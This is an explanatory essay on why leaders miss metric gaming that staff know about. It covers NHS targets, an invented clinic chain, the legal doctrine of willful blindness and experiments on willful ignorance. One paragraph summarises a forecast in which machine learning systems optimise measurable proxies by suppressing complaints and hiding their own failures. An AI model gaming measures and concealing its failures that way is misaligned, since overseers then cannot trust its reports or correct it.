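# Why senior leaders fail to see metric gaming that their staff know about

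## How a leader can be the last to know

A metric is a number that an organization uses to judge or reward people in place of a result that is harder to measure. Health services count days of waiting because good care is hard to count, and police forces count reported crimes because there is no record of the crimes they prevent. Gaming means improving the metric without producing the result it stands for, either by falsifying records or by doing only what the metric measures. When gaming is discovered, the people who worked close to it usually knew, while the people at the top often say they did not. Psychologists, economists, lawyers and sociologists have tried to explain this difference, and they disagree about what the leaders were thinking.

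Sir Matthew Rycroft, until recently the most senior civil servant at Britain's Home Office, told the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethics, that when something goes wrong, "it is never the case that no one knew what was going on." Those who knew were quite often junior frontline staff who felt that raising the alarm was not their job, according to Global Government Forum's *Public sector bodies must learn lessons to avert major failures*. The committee's own summary is titled *When something goes wrong, it is often the case that 'someone knew'* (2025), and its "often" is probably safer than Rycroft's "never." Inquiries study the failures that became scandals, and a warning is much easier to spot in the files once everyone knows the outcome.

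### Why organizations manage by numbers

The head of a large organization cannot watch the work. In *What's measured is what matters*, Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood (2006) treat targets as a form of indirect control, which they think any complex system needs. Someone sets a measurable goal in advance, someone monitors performance against it, and the measured performance has consequences. Managers often like targets too, because before targets they had to pursue conflicting, half-stated goals and failed at least one whatever they did.

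Targets can also work, or at least the numbers can improve a great deal, so a leader who sees a figure improve after setting a target has some reason to believe it. From 2001, the National Health Service (NHS) in England published a rating of zero to three stars for each of its local organizations, called trusts, and the chief executive of a trust that missed the key targets risked dismissal. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that the number of patients in England waiting more than 12 months for hospital admission fell from 67,000 in March 1998 to 24 in March 2005. Between 2001 and 2003, reported waits got worse in Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings.

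### An invented clinic chain

Suppose a company runs forty clinics, ten in each of four regions. The chief executive sets a target that 90 percent of patients should see a doctor within 14 days of asking. Clinic managers earn a bonus for meeting the target, and each regional director's bonus depends on the average for their ten clinics.

At one clinic, 200 patients ask for an appointment in a month, and the doctors can see only 120 of them, or 60 percent, within 14 days. The clinic manager tells the scheduler, who answers the phone and enters each request in the booking system, that he cannot report 60 percent to his superiors again. So for 70 of the 80 patients who cannot be seen in time, she writes the name in a notebook and enters the request only when an appointment less than 14 days away opens up. The recorded figure rises to 190 out of 200, or 95 percent, though no patient sees a doctor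 sooner.

The scheduler at a second clinic refuses to book anyone more than 14 days ahead. When those slots are full, she asks patients to call again next month. The waits she records are accurate and her clinic reports 100 percent compliance, but the records leave out the patients who gave up calling.

The regional director averages ten such figures, and the chief executive reads four regional averages on one page. Bevan and Hood list what a met target may mean. All may be well. The clinics may have improved waiting times but let something unmeasured get worse, such as the length of each consultation. They may have met the target without serving its purpose, as the second clinic did. Or they may have missed the target and concealed it, as the first did. She cannot tell from the page which of these happened.

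Something similar to the second clinic's case happened in English general practice. The government wanted every patient to be offered an appointment with a family doctor within two working days, and many practices responded by refusing to book further ahead. In one survey, 30 percent of patients said they could not book three or more working days in advance. When a voter complained about this to the prime minister, Tony Blair, in a televised question session during the 2005 election campaign, he was apparently nonplussed, according to Bevan and Hood, though receptionists and patients across the country could have explained the problem to him.

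Other English cases did more harm. A hospital eye service in Bristol met its target for new outpatients by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years. Bevan and Hood report that inspectors found evidence in a third of ambulance trusts that someone had "corrected" response times to bring them under the eight-minute target. A graph of the times showed a spike at eight minutes, where accurate records would have shown a gradual decline.

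### Who writes the report

The clinic manager's bonus depends on the waiting-time figure, which the manager's own staff produce. This arrangement is normal, mostly because checking the figure independently costs more. The scheduler records each request for an appointment when taking the call. To get the same fact independently, the company would have to pay a second person to listen in or to phone patients afterwards.

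Much of the data behind the NHS star ratings came from the organizations being rated, and no one audited it systematically. In 2002 the Audit Commission, then a public spending watchdog, made spot checks at 41 trusts and found reporting errors in at least one indicator at 19 of them. Bevan and Hood count three trusts where it found evidence of deliberate misreporting. A later round of checks at 55 trusts found that the errors did not undermine the national trends. But patient surveys differed from the official figures. In 2004–05 the official share of emergency patients dealt with within four hours was 96 percent, while 77 percent of surveyed patients reported a stay that short. Gaming may not explain the whole gap, because patients misremember.

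Bevan and Hood suggest that a suspicious reader could see the missing audit as a "Nelson's eye" game, named after the admiral who put a telescope to his blind eye to avoid seeing an order to withdraw. The center of government wanted good figures as much as the hospitals did. Hood (2006) drew on documents and interviews with senior officials in London and found that the managers of the target system took reported gains at face value, spent little on checking them and had no coherent strategy against gaming. Research on the Swedish labor market administration describes *collaborative gaming*, in which departments and agencies skew targets or measurements together because the department wants its program to look well designed and the agency wants to hit its numbers. Two illustrative case studies cannot establish how common this is, but they make it harder to assume that the person at the top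 is always being fooled. The clinic chain's chief executive, who has a board to impress, also has a reason to want good figures.

An improving figure can also be hard to explain when nobody has shown any gaming. Part of the recent fall in England's waiting list for planned care comes from "unreported removals," which are entries that leave the list without a matching record of completed treatment. The health department said they made up 15 percent of the reduction, according to Healthcare Management's *Government denies massaging NHS waiting lists*, and told critics that such removals were proportionally more common before the pandemic. Some are probably treatments that a hospital completed but did not report, and others are duplicates or missed appointments. Nuffield Trust's *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down* says it is impossible to work out from public data how many are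 unreported treatments. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *NHS England's Referral to Treatment RTT* asks for more analysis of why entries close.

Writers on AI risk care about this problem because of a scenario in Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. Its first part argues that machine learning will widen the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not, amplifying a bias that institutions already have. Law enforcement, for instance, would reduce complaints and increase people's reported sense of security, eventually by suppressing complaints and hiding its own failures. People would patch the measures until doing so became too complex for them, and there might never be a point when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. The essay is a forecast and offers no data. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* doubts that the first part is likely enough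 to worry about, but calls none of its own objections decisive.

### Information cultures

In the clinic chain, whether the scheduler's knowledge of the notebook travels upward depends partly on what she expects to happen to people who bring bad news. The sociologist Ron Westrum classified organizations by how they handle information. In a "pathological" organization, people use it in struggles for power. In a "bureaucratic" one, they send it through the standard channels and attend to their own department. In a "generative" one, they get it to whoever needs it for the work. In the usual table of the three types, reproduced in *Westrum Typology*, messengers are "shot" in pathological organizations, neglected in bureaucratic ones and trained in generative ones. Westrum thought that leaders create these climates through what they visibly care about, because staff learn quickly what earns rewards.

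*Generative organizational culture*, DORA's guide for software teams, lists Westrum's three conditions for good information. The information must answer a question the receiver needs answered, arrive in time, and come in a form the receiver can use. The chief executive's one-page summary arrives on time and is easy to read, but it doesn't show whether patients are seeing doctors sooner, which is what she needs to know.

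Staff can misjudge which kind of organization they work in. *Bad management can cost you billions*, from Copenhagen Business School (CBS) Executive Education, applies the typology to the case of the surgeon Paolo Macchiarini, whose colleagues warned that he was falsifying research and carrying out procedures that contributed to patients' deaths. They expected the formal response of a bureaucracy, but were threatened with dismissal and reported to the police, which would have taught anyone watching that speaking up was risky.

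The typology has limits as an explanation. Westrum conceded that the link between culture and safety needed more proof. The typology is also somewhat circular, because its types are partly defined by how information flows. Calling the clinic chain pathological therefore does not by itself explain why the regional director said nothing. Explaining that requires knowing what each person stood to lose and what each thought they were looking at.

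### Five states of knowledge

Suppose the notebook comes to light and the chief executive tells her board, "I did not know." She may have been in any of five states of mind.

| State | What happened in the clinic chain | Concept that explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Never told | The scheduler and her manager kept quiet, or the facts sat in separate offices where nobody put them together | The MUM effect, people's reluctance to pass on bad news, even news they did not cause; or structural secrecy, Diane Vaughan's term for the way division of labor and hierarchy hide information without anyone concealing it |
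| Told in softened form | The regional director wrote of "some inconsistencies in data entry" | Upward filtering, the loss or softening of bad news as reports pass from lower to higher levels |
| Suspected and did not ask | She thought the jump from 60 to 95 percent was very probably false, and called off an audit so as not to find out | Willful blindness; psychologists and economists use the broader term willful ignorance for declining easily available information because it would be unwelcome |
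| Told and reinterpreted it | She heard about the notebook and took it for a sensible way to manage a queue | Normalization of deviance, the gradual process by which a group comes to treat departures from its own standard as acceptable |
| Knew and denied it | She knew what the notebook was for and told the board that the figures were sound | An open secret, if people at every level knew and the company did not officially acknowledge it |

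Plausible deniability, an arrangement that lets a leader credibly say they were not told, fits more than one row. If the chief executive makes it known that she wants results and no details about scheduling, she may deliberately put herself in the first state. In the fifth state, the same arrangement makes a lie more believable.

The states call for different blame. A chief executive whom nobody told may still be at fault for tying bonuses to a number and letting the people who earned them record it. That is a failure of management, which most people would judge less harshly than a lie. Suspecting and not asking falls somewhere between the two, though criminal courts, under a strict test, treat it as equal to knowledge. The fourth state, in which she had the facts and misread them sincerely but conveniently, may be the hardest to judge.

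They also need different remedies. If the problem is silence or softening, it may help to create a route to the top that bypasses the managers in between, such as an audit or a hotline, or to change how the organization treats bad news. Chalmers (2025), speaking as chair of the Committee on Standards in Public Life in *Early Warning Signs report launch*, argued that organizations should judge leaders by whether they deal with problems and learn from them, not by their skill at "making them go away." Chalmers also described a contributor to the committee's review who constantly looked for mismatches between the formal paperwork and other evidence, and investigated any they found. The clinic chain's chief executive could check for such a mismatch in an afternoon by phoning twenty patients.

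But a hotline does little for a leader who suspects gaming and prefers not to ask, because she can leave its reports unread. Someone else then needs the duty to ask, and she must not have the power to cancel the audit. A leader who reinterprets what she hears already has enough information. She needs an outsider who still holds the original standard and will tell her that the notebook breaches it. If she knew all along, better reporting won't help, and the remedy is an outside investigation backed by penalties. In the scandal over waiting times at US veterans' hospitals, senior officials had received warnings for years, so "nobody told them" was the wrong diagnosis.

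It is hard to tell afterwards which state a leader was in. "I did not know" is true in the first state and false in the fifth, and a leader in any of the three between could say it and half believe it. People in the same chain can also be in different states at once. For example, the clinic manager may know, the regional director may suspect, and the chief executive may have read a softened memo. Blair's surprise on television would make sense if nobody had told him, and nearly as much sense if he had read a bland line about booking practices and moved on. If anything settles the matter, it is usually a document, such as a dated memo or an email calling off an audit.

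## Willful blindness and how it differs from knowledge, recklessness and carelessness

Suppose an email shows that the clinic chain's chief executive called off an audit of waiting times. That doesn't prove she knew about the notebook. Judges have dealt with cases like hers since the nineteenth century, because many crimes require that the defendant acted "knowingly," and someone who deliberately avoided finding out can truthfully deny knowing.

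Under the doctrine of willful blindness, a court may treat some people who avoided a fact as if they had known it. Lawyers also call the doctrine deliberate ignorance or conscious avoidance, and they call the version that American judges read to juries the "ostrich" instruction. Simons (2022) cites federal cases on foreign bribery, environmental crime, fraud and failure to pay child support.

### The copied deep fryer

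The usual American statement of the test comes from a dispute over deep fryers. In 1997 the American company Sunbeam asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, to supply it with fryers. Pentalpha bought a fryer in Hong Kong made by the French company SEB and copied everything except its cosmetic features. Pentalpha's chief executive, John Sham, was a named inventor on numerous US patents and knew well that goods for overseas markets usually carry no US patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether it had the right to sell its fryer, but did not tell him that the fryer was a copy. The lawyer did not find SEB's patent and wrote a letter saying that the fryer infringed none of the patents he had found.

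SEB sued, and the case reached the US Supreme Court as *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), named after Pentalpha's parent company. The Court held that liability for inducing someone else to infringe a patent requires knowledge of the infringement. There was no direct evidence that Pentalpha knew of the patent before SEB sued Sunbeam, but Justice Samuel Alito's majority opinion held that willful blindness could meet the knowledge requirement. The defendant must believe there is a "high probability" that the fact is true and must take "deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact." The first part of the test depends on what the defendant actually believed, regardless of what a reasonable person would have believed.

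Alito could think of no reason for withholding the fact from the lawyer except to "manufacture a claim of plausible deniability." Sham had commissioned a report but left out the fact that would have made it useful. The clinic chain's chief executive could do the same by asking auditors to check whether the regional averages follow from the entries in the booking system, which they would confirm, without telling them about a rumor of a notebook.

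The lower court had used a looser test, which required only that Pentalpha "deliberately disregarded a known risk." Alito objected that a known risk can be much smaller than a high probability, and that indifference to a risk takes no active effort. Pentalpha still lost because Alito thought the evidence met the stricter test, although the trial judge had not given the jury that test.

The case was civil, but criminal courts use much the same test. *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, adds that jurors may not find knowledge if the defendant actually believed the fact was untrue, or was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish."

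### A secret compartment and a side street

How much a person must do to avoid a fact is less clear, and two older criminal cases pull in different directions.

In a bar in Tijuana, a stranger who gave his name as Ray offered to sell marijuana to a man named Jewell and his friend. When they declined, he offered $100 for driving a car across the border to Los Angeles. The friend refused because, he said, "it didn't sound right to me." Jewell accepted, and customs officers found 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment between the trunk and the rear seat. According to a drug agent, Jewell said he had thought there was probably something illegal in the car and had looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the trunk. At trial he admitted seeing "a void" in the trunk, which he did not investigate.

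In *United States v. Jewell*, the trial judge told the jury that it could convict Jewell even if he was not actually aware of the marijuana, provided that his ignorance was entirely the result of a conscious purpose to avoid the truth. Browning (1976), writing for a majority of the Ninth Circuit, upheld the conviction. He argued that deliberate ignorance and positive knowledge are equally culpable, and that in ordinary speech people "know" things of which they are less than certain. He also worried that drug traffickers would exploit a defense of deliberate ignorance. But he meant the rule to be narrow, and quoted the English legal scholar Glanville Williams, who would apply it "only where it can almost be said that the defendant actually knew."

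Anthony Kennedy, then an appeals judge, dissented. He argued that a child whose mother hands him a gift-wrapped package in Mexico may purposely carry it home without learning what is inside, but is innocent unless he is aware of a high probability that it contains drugs. He therefore thought the instruction should have explicitly required that awareness, as *Global-Tech* later did.

Jewell did nothing more to stay ignorant than stop looking, and that would not have satisfied the judges in the second case. Nicholas Janis owned two houses on a lot in a Chicago suburb and rented one to acquaintances in a gambling ring, who used it to take bets by telephone. The house was a short way down a side street off the road he drove to work every day. The prosecution argued that he could easily have driven past to see what was going on.

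In *United States v. Giovanetti*, Posner (1990) held that this was not enough for an ostrich instruction, and Janis won a new trial. He wrote that ostriches, as people imagine them, "are not merely careless birds" but take steps to avoid bad news. Janis would have been an ostrich if the house had stood on the main road and he had changed his route to avoid passing it. In fact, he "failed to display curiosity" but did nothing to stop the truth from reaching him.

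Posner accepted that avoidance could be purely mental, "a cutting off of one's normal curiosity by an effort of will." He found no evidence of that in Janis's case, and in most cases it is hard to imagine what such evidence would be.

### The neighboring states of mind

*Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant* (Sarch, 2019) gives a corporate example of willful blindness. The chief executive of an imaginary car company suspects that middle managers are doctoring emissions tests, and his advisers offer to investigate. He tells them to spend the money on the new headquarters, never to mention the matter to him again, and to avoid discussing it with engineers who might know. Changing a few details of the clinic story gives examples of the other states of mind that people confuse with willful blindness.

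The chief executive knows about the notebook if the clinic manager shows it to her and explains it. Criminal lawyers do not require absolute certainty for knowledge. In Sarch's account, a person knows something if it is true and she is practically certain of it. The chief executive would therefore also know if three schedulers had separately described the notebook to her and she believed them.

She is reckless if she is aware of a substantial and unjustified risk that the figures are false and presents them as sound anyway. Perhaps she puts the risk at one in three, can't check before the board meets, and hopes for the best. She isn't willfully blind, because she hasn't avoided any information. Sarch would also call someone reckless rather than willfully ignorant if they thought the damaging fact 60 percent likely, could not feasibly investigate, and made no effort to stay ignorant. He would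 call a person willfully ignorant who put the chance at only 30 or 40 percent and deliberately avoided finding out. That seems to fall short of the Supreme Court's "high probability," though the Court did not put a number on that phrase.

She is negligent if she should have noticed the risk and didn't. The jump from 60 to 95 percent at one clinic raises the average of a ten-clinic region by only 3.5 points, so she could easily miss it in the one-page summary. But if she reads the clinic's own figures in an appendix and knows that it has hired no doctors, she ought to suspect something. If she doesn't, she has been careless, not willfully blind.

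Sincere self-deception is harder to separate from willful blindness. Suppose the clinic's chief executive sees the jump, feels uneasy, and persuades herself that new booking software explains it, so that she believes the figures by the time she signs the annual report. *Willful ignorance and self-deception* argues that the two are distinct psychological kinds, although writers often treat one as a form of the other. A willfully blind chief executive would still suspect the figures and avoid the evidence, but this one no longer suspects them. Under the Ninth Circuit's instruction, her sincere belief protects her. That makes her legally safer than an executive who admits her suspicions to herself and cancels the audit, which seems a little perverse, though jurors are free to doubt that she sincerely held such a convenient belief.

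Lack of time can also look like avoidance. She suspects something, writes "check the waiting times" in her diary, and then spends six weeks dealing with a flood that has closed three clinics. Sarch treats someone who meant to investigate but forgot or was distracted as inadvertent or negligent. The excuse gets weaker each time she postpones the check. In *Iterated Reckless Ignorance as a Substitute for Knowledge*, a chapter of the same book, he argues that courts should go beyond the present doctrine to cover some people who repeatedly fail to inquire, even though they don't intend to remain ignorant.

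### Are the willfully blind as culpable as those who know?

Courts often invoke this claim, which Sarch calls the equal culpability thesis, but rarely examine it. He states it as a comparison between two people who do the same forbidden act in the same circumstances, except that one knows the incriminating fact and the other is willfully ignorant of it. According to the thesis, the willfully ignorant person is at least as culpable.

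The close matching matters because, on a looser reading, a defendant would only need to be as culpable as *somebody* who could be guilty of the crime. A secretary whose domineering boss bullies her into helping with a fraud acts knowingly but deserves relatively little blame. An accountant who was slightly lazy in dealing with a fraudulent client might deserve about as much. On the looser reading, a court could then convict him of knowingly helping the fraud, which Sarch thinks is absurd.

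So imagine two chief executives, Anna and Beth, who each tell their board that the waiting-time figures are sound. Anna has seen the notebook. Beth thinks it very probable that someone is falsifying the records, and has canceled an audit so as not to find out. The argument that Beth is as culpable as Anna goes roughly as follows:

1. When Beth spoke to the board, she believed that the figures were very probably false.
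2. She could have found out at reasonable cost and deliberately chose not to.
3. By vouching for the figures anyway, she showed as little regard for the patients and the board as Anna did.
4. People who do the same wrong with the same disregard for others are equally culpable.
5. So Beth is as culpable as Anna.

To convict Beth of an offense that requires knowledge, a court also needs a sixth step:

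6. If Beth is as culpable as someone who knew, a court may treat her as if she had known.

The first two steps only describe willful blindness, and the fourth is close to Sarch's own theory that people are culpable to the extent that their actions show insufficient regard for legally protected interests. The third is much more doubtful. Beth's belief and her speech to the board already make her reckless, so her decision to cancel the audit must alone account for the difference in culpability between recklessness and knowledge.

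For some people it probably does. In *Contrived Ignorance*, Luban (1999) describes how criminal defense lawyers rarely ask a client "Did you do it?" To preserve deniability, they ask what evidence the police have and cut off a client who seems eager to confess. Luban distinguishes the fox, who has decided to go ahead whatever the truth is and plans his deniability, from the ostrich, who cannot face the news. If Beth is a fox, she canceled the audit to give herself an excuse, and it is hard to see why that excuse should count in her favor. If she is an ostrich, she might have corrected the figures at once had someone put the notebook on her desk, whereas Anna saw the notebook and lied.

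Luban sorts the cases by what the person would have done had they known. That seems morally right, but it is difficult to apply at trial. A jury would have to decide how Beth would have behaved with knowledge she took care to avoid, and she will naturally say that she would have behaved well.

Another objection is that some people have good reasons not to know. Deborah Hellman's *Willfully Blind for Good Reason* (2009) argues that certain lawyers and doctors are justified in remaining ignorant of whether a client or patient is telling the truth. She proposes that chosen ignorance is culpable only when the choice is unjustified. A chief executive can also have a good reason. If an outside investigator is already examining the waiting times and has asked her not to question the staff, she behaves properly if she deliberately avoids learning more, even if she strongly suspects gaming.

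Courts disagree about whether a defendant's motive for staying ignorant should matter. Sarch cites decisions from three federal appeals courts that required the motive to be having a defense if prosecuted, but most appeals courts do not require this. He sides with the majority, partly because criminal courts do not usually consider motives when they decide guilt. Simons, by contrast, treats willful blindness as recklessness plus a culpable motive.

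Kennedy attacked the sixth step. By 2011 he was on the Supreme Court, and he dissented in *Global-Tech* as he had in *Jewell* 35 years earlier. "Willful blindness is not knowledge," he wrote, and judges should not extend a statute by analogy. A person can think a fact highly probable and still conclude that it is false. He was also not sure that a lawyer who avoids learning that a client is lying on the witness stand is as culpable as one who knowingly arranges the lie. His main point, though, was that even if the two are equally bad, the legislature wrote "knowing," and only the legislature may change it. Husak and Callender's *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis* treats the doctrine as a test of the principle of legality, that there should be no punishment without a law.

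Sarch replies that where the courts' defenses of the doctrine fall short, a legislature could write the rule into the statute. That would answer the objection about who makes the law, but the third step would still need defending. Kennedy's own solution was simpler. Jurors usually have to infer knowledge from conduct anyway, and an attempt to get rid of the evidence may itself suggest that the person knew. On that view, the email calling off the audit might help show that the chief executive knew about the gaming all along.

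The argument seems strong for the fox but rather weak for an ostrich who would have stopped if she had known. That ostrich seems worse than someone who took a risk, but not as bad as Anna.

### Four hard cases

A director sits on the clinic chain's board for five years, reads the regional averages every quarter and never asks where they come from. He does nothing to stop anyone from telling him about the notebook. If he never suspected anything, he is at most careless. If he suspected strongly and kept quiet, Posner's comparison with the side street suggests that he still isn't willfully blind, because he took no step to keep the truth away. A director who fails to monitor may breach a separate duty under company law.

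The cases are not consistent, though. In 2002 Posner's court upheld an ostrich instruction against two gun sellers who had asked no follow-up questions in suspicious circumstances (Wisconsin Law Journal, 2002). One of them, Inglese, testified that he would ask nothing further if a customer had a state firearm card and said he was buying the guns for himself. Perhaps the difference is that Inglese dealt directly with the buyer and had a settled practice of not asking, while Janis would have had to turn off his usual road. *Global-Tech*'s later phrase "deliberate actions" points toward the stricter view, but in a footnote to the same passage Alito quoted an appeals court that considered it enough for the defendant to have "intentionally failed to investigate." Sarch's definition also includes deliberate failures to take reasonable steps.

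On either view, someone has to show that the director decided not to ask. A note to a colleague saying "better not to raise this" would help a good deal. Without evidence like that, five years of silence don't show whether he was avoiding the answer, trusted the managers or never thought about the question.

The canceled audit is easier to judge because canceling is a specific act with a date, but the judgment still depends on what the chief executive believed and why she canceled. If she suspected nothing and wanted to save money, she isn't willfully blind. If she thought the figures very probably false and wrote that she would rather not find out, she plainly is. The case is harder if she strongly suspects gaming but also needs the money for a new roof. Sarch reports that most courts require a purpose of staying ignorant, while some suggest that it is enough to know that one's action will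 have that effect. He favors the wider reading, which would count her as willfully blind even though she needed the money.

A leader can also stay ignorant in a subtler way, by setting an alarm so that it seldom sounds. Suppose the company phones a sample of patients and compares the share who say they were seen in time with the share each clinic recorded. Software alerts the chief executive when the gap exceeds a threshold she chooses. The clinic with the notebook records 95 percent of patients as seen in time when the true figure is 60, a gap of 35 points. If she sets the threshold at 40, the alarm will never sound for that clinic. She may have an innocent reason, since patients misremember their waits and a low threshold would produce many false alarms. The case against her would be much stronger if a technician had shown her which clinics a threshold of 30 would flag, and she had then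 chosen 40.

Whether she meets the first part of the test also depends on whether the charge concerns false records somewhere in the company or at one named clinic. Suppose she thinks that each of the forty clinics has a 5 percent chance of falsifying its records, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is doing so is then 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87 percent. She therefore believes it very probable that some clinic is gaming the target, but very improbable that any particular clinic is.

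A board can also miss gaming because each member knows only part of the evidence. One director might know that a clinic's figure jumped from 60 to 95 percent, another that the clinic hired no doctors, and a third that the receptionist wrote a neighbor's name in a notebook. Together these facts would make gaming very probable. But nobody on the board is willfully blind, because no director believes gaming is probable and none has avoided finding out. This case is close to structural secrecy.

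Prosecutors have sometimes got round the problem with the collective corporate knowledge doctrine, which adds together what different employees knew and attributes the total to the company. Savage and McCrary (2012), in *The New Willful Blindness Doctrine After Global-Tech*, thought that the Global-Tech decision might call broad use of that doctrine into question. Their doubt is understandable, because no individual subjectively believed the combined facts. Sarch would attribute knowledge to the company when its employees culpably keep others inside it ignorant. That might apply if the chair had arranged the committees so that the three directors never shared what they knew, but not if the committees had simply developed that way.

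In everyday speech, people call leaders willfully blind on much less evidence than a court would need. Writing about the 2008 financial crisis, the federal judge Jed Rakoff wondered whether a banker who failed to inquire into growing signs of mortgage fraud "did not want to know what such inquiries would reveal." That may well be true of some bankers, but carelessness or misplaced trust could also explain a failure to inquire. On Posner's reading, even a banker with strong suspicions would be willfully blind only if he made some effort to avoid the answer.

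Some philosophers count people as willfully blind even if they suspected nothing. Sarch gives the example of a host who should realize that his salad dressing may contain seafood. His dislike of a guest with a seafood allergy subconsciously keeps him from thinking of this, and he serves the salad without checking. Sarch accepts that this may fairly be called "willful" in moral criticism, but he classes it as negligence in criminal law.

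## Why a leader may prefer not to ask

How harshly we should judge a leader for avoiding a fact depends partly on why she avoided it. The clinic chain's chief executive may avoid asking about gaming simply because she is better off not knowing, even if asking takes no effort. Good figures earn her money and praise, and she will be in more trouble over any gaming that comes to light if she knew about it.

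### A worked example

Suppose that good waiting-time figures are worth 100 to a leader, in a unit that combines her bonus and her standing with the board. She thinks there is a 30 percent chance that staff are gaming the figures. A free audit would show whether they are. If it finds gaming and she stops it, the figures fall and she loses the 100. If the gaming continues, there is a 20 percent chance that a journalist or a regulator exposes it. She then loses 200 if she did not know about the gaming and 400 if she did.

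| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Not asking | 100 − (0.30 × 0.20 × 200) | 88 |
| Asking and carrying on | 100 − (0.30 × 0.20 × 400) | 76 |
| Asking and stopping any gaming | 0.70 × 100 | 70 |

Free information can hurt the leader here because learning the answer doubles her penalty for exposure. Normally it can't hurt someone making a decision, because she can ignore it. If the penalty for exposure were 200 whether or not she asked, asking and carrying on would also be worth 88, and she would have no reason to avoid the audit.

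She still prefers not to ask as her suspicion grows. If the chance of gaming is 90 percent, not asking is worth 64, asking and carrying on 28, and asking and stopping 10. She loses something only if there is gaming, when she would lose 100 for certain by stopping it but an average of 40 (20 percent of 200) by staying ignorant. So she prefers not to ask even when her suspicion is strong enough to meet the "high probability" part of the legal test for willful blindness.

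If the risk of exposure rose to 50 percent, not asking would be worth 100 − (0.30 × 0.50 × 200), or 70, no more than asking and stopping the gaming. Raising the penalty for an ignorant leader from 200 to 500, with exposure still at 20 percent, also brings the value of not asking down to 70. But if only that penalty rises, then once it passes 400 her best choice is to ask and let the gaming carry on, which is still worth 76. To make her stop the gaming, the penalty for a leader who knew must reach 500 too.

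Raising the penalty only for leaders who knew about the gaming doesn't make a leader more likely to ask. If the penalty rises to 800, the value to her of asking and then letting the gaming continue falls to 52, so she would stop any gaming she found. But she won't look for it, because not asking is still worth 88.

The board could also reduce what the leader loses by being honest. If she lost less than 40, instead of 100, by uncovering and stopping the gaming, she would do better to ask. Chalmers's advice to judge leaders by how they deal with problems would have roughly this effect.

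### One click away

The example leaves out her conscience, which might make her ask anyway or give her another reason not to. In the experiment that started the research on this question, ignorance brought no career or legal advantage.

In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Dana, Weber and Kuang used a version of the "dictator game," in which one participant, the dictator, decides how much money an anonymous partner gets. Spiekermann's *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (2013) describes the choice between option A, which paid the dictator $6 and the partner $1, and option B, which paid each of them $5. When dictators knew these payoffs, 74 percent chose B.

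Other dictators knew only their own payoffs. The partner's payoffs were equally likely to be the other way round, with A giving the partner $5 and B giving $1, which made A better for both of them. A dictator could find out for free by clicking a button. Forty-four percent did not click, and 86 percent of those took the $6. Among those who clicked and learned that A would hurt the partner, only 25 percent chose it.

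People who simply cared how the money was divided would always have clicked. Dana and colleagues concluded that much apparent fairness is illusory, because people act fairly when the situation is clear but use uncertainty as an excuse when they can. Spiekermann's kinder interpretation, from his work with Weiss, is that some participants may think fairness requires a sacrifice only when they know it will help. A chief executive who thinks this way could sincerely believe that her duty to stop gaming begins when someone shows her the notebook. That belief would be convenient for her, but she might apply the same rule to other people.

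The finding has held up fairly well. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in experiments of this type. Forty percent avoided information they could easily have had. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when the experimenters supplied the information, a fall from 55 percent to 39 percent according to Vu's *Combatting Willful Ignorance*.

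Vu and colleagues think that people avoid the information partly to keep a good opinion of themselves while acting selfishly. Some participants may just have been distracted or confused, but those who chose to find out were 7 percentage points more likely to choose altruistically than those who received the information without asking. If distraction or confusion alone explained the ignorance, the two groups should have been equally altruistic.

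This suggests that self-image plays a role, but doesn't separate it from other explanations. Someone who doesn't care about the partner has no reason to click and needs no excuse. A mixture of indifferent and confused participants could produce both the fall in altruism and the 7-point gap. Vu claims only that the need for an excuse was part of the motive.

Other experiments give better evidence that people seek excuses. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reviews some in which participants stayed ignorant even when it cost them money, which an indifferent person would not do. Participants who were uninformed by default also readily looked at the information when ignorance no longer gave them an excuse. But Grossman and Hua accept that inattention and limited memory may explain a sizable portion of the ignorance. Self-image probably explains part of the rest,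 but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

The rate of ignorance also depends heavily on the setting. Across 14 published studies it ranged from 16 to 73 percent, with a median of 44. Time pressure raised it. Some studies found no effect, including studies of Norwegian participants and of donations. In an experiment that Grossman published in 2014, ignorance was most common when participants had to click to see the payoffs. It fell sharply when they had to choose whether to see them, and again when they saw them unless they declined. A chief executive who has to commission an audit is like a participant who must click. If the audit results arrive every quarter unless she cancels them, she has to act to stay ignorant.

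### Does ignorance reduce blame?

The worked example assumes that people punish an ignorant leader less than one who knew. Bartling, Engl and Weber (2014), in *Does willful ignorance deflect punishment?*, tested this by adding a third participant, who could punish the dictator after seeing the decision and the payoffs. When the outcome was unfair, dictators who had chosen not to look received less punishment than dictators who had looked and then chosen the same outcome. This supports the direction of the example's gap between 200 and 400, but the size of the gap is invented.

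When the outcome was fair, the willfully ignorant dictators received more punishment than those who had looked. In the worked example, this extra punishment would be a penalty for not asking, whatever happened at the clinics. If the penalty exceeded 18, asking and stopping any gaming would be better than not asking. But the chief executive faces it only if somebody notices that she could have asked.

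It therefore helps her if her ignorance looks accidental. People blame willfully ignorant agents less than knowing ones but more than those who were ignorant by accident, according to *A Framework for Blaming Willful Ignorance*, a review by Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2025). In one experiment it covers, participants read about a chief executive who launched a harmful product without knowing about the harm. They thought he was more likely to have launched it even with that knowledge if he had chosen not to know. When participants were told what he would have done had he known, it mattered less whether his ignorance was deliberate. Ordinary people seem to reason much as Luban does about the fox and the ostrich. They are also more forgiving when the information was expensive to get, so a leader who says she couldn't afford an audit has a better excuse than one who says she didn't want to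 know.

### Choosing who decides and who reports

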